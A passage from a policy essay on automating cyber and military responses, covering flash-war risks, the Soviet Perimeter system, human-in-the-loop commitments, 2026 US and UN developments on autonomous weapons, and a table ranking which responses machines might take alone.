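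Withers has a similar fear about cyber conflict, where both sides may be able to "hack back" automatically. But he also notes that a state without automated defences could suffer irreversible harm while its diplomats are still talking. Refusing to automate therefore doesn't guarantee safety, though this is a much stronger reason to automate protection than to automate retaliation.

Critics of the flash-war argument point out that faster decisions don't make weapons travel faster. A missile from another continent still takes half an hour to arrive, and an army takes days to move, so most of a war can't happen that quickly. The flash-war argument applies best where weapons take almost no time to arrive, as in cyber conflict, with lasers or at very short range. This is a good objection to the idea that an entire war could happen in a minute, but a fast exchange might still start a slower war.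 If an automatic cyber response got into computers that also control nuclear forces, the country that owns them could mistake it for preparation for a first strike.

Horowitz, a political scientist who has worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, questions whether governments would build such systems. Leaders want to control escalation themselves, and generals want weapons that work, so both have reasons not to let machines make decisions that could destroy their country. He adds that people also make fatal mistakes when they are tired or angry, and that faster detection could give leaders more time to think, such as three extra minutes for the president if a machine confirms a launch that much sooner.

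The Soviet Union is a partial counterexample. By most accounts, its Perimeter system could pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the general staff didn't answer. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Horowitz expects countries to take such risks mainly when they doubt that their nuclear forces would survive an attack. He mentions North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as more likely to be tempted. His view fits the logic of first strikes, but he says there is too little evidence to test these predictions.

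He suggests an agreement on incidents between autonomous weapons, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. The two sides would share information about how they use such weapons, so that each could tell an accident from an attack. The agreement could prevent a misunderstanding from growing into a war over the following days, but the two sides could not meet in time to stop an exchange that lasts a minute.

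### Rules on human control

No treaty specifically bans automated nuclear launch. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government promised to keep "a 'human in the loop'" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise therefore extends to the warnings the president receives. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political commitments, and either government could abandon its commitments without breaking a treaty.

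In June 2026, President Trump replaced the 2024 US national security memorandum on AI and its accompanying guidance (Edwards 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). The old guidance had repeated the promise to keep a human in the loop for nuclear weapons. One of the documents containing that promise is therefore no longer in force, though this doesn't show that nuclear policy has changed.

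The American rules for other weapons don't require a person to approve each shot. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". New autonomous weapons usually need a review by senior officials, but systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks are exempt if an operator supervises them. In such attacks, approving every shot would take too long.

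The June memorandum also requires an updated directive, according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In July, Tan wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

Pentagon planners are preparing for more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April without announcing it. A person now starts each action, but the new doctrine describes future systems in which AI does so while a person monitors it. The doctrine cites the speed of war as a reason the armed forces "may" need completely autonomous systems. It also calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always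 in the loop for critical operational decisions.

The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. For now it is only a proposal. Officials have until October 2027 to work out how to set it up, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

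International rules are further off. A UN expert group agreed in September on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, and in October, 163 states called for negotiations. On 21 November, a conference in Geneva gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument, but left open whether it would be binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and the conference chose the word "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Any treaty will therefore come after several more years of progress in AI.

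### Which responses to delegate

The table starts with the responses that are easiest to undo.

| Response | How to undo a mistake | Should a machine decide alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a user to log in again | The user logs in | Yes |
| Isolate an office computer or suspend an account | Restore access within minutes | Yes, up to a cap |
| Isolate a computer that others depend on | Reconnect it, though the interruption may have done lasting harm | Only if the owner has agreed beforehand |
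| Send an update to every computer | Withdraw it, then perhaps repair computers by hand | Only in stages |
| Damage the attacker's computers | Often impossible | No |
| Shoot down an incoming missile | Impossible | Only during an attack, under supervision |
| Launch a nuclear weapon | Impossible | No |

The case for delegating the first two rows is fairly strong even without independent containment times, because false alarms do so little harm. The security team should keep a few emergency accounts that the defence can't suspend, in case an attacker turns it against them. The case for the third row depends on what the computer does. A clinic can reconnect an isolated laptop and lose only time, but if the computer runs the monitors in intensive care, a patient may die in the ten minutes before somebody reconnects it.

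Damaging the attacker's computers is a poor candidate for automation because attackers often work through hijacked machines, so an automatic counterattack could hit a hospital's server. Counterattacking is also the cyber response most likely to start a flash war, and it does little for the defender that blocking the traffic wouldn't.

Missile defence is an exception to the order of the table. Nobody can undo a shot, but a ship's crew may have only seconds to respond, and a mistake usually destroys one aircraft, not a city. The safety of automatic mode depends largely on when the crew switches it on. If the system raises one false alarm a day, nearly all its alarms are false in peacetime, but on a day when 20 real missiles arrive, 20 of its 21 alarms are real. The Patriot batteries in Iraq had much worse odds, because friendly aircraft made tens of thousands of flights while Iraq fired only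 a few dozen missiles.

A comparable change in the odds would not justify launching nuclear weapons automatically. Even in a crisis, a false alarm could start the war everyone was trying to avoid, and launching in response to a real attack wouldn't stop the missiles already on their way. Missile submarines are a safer way to deal with the short time available to respond.
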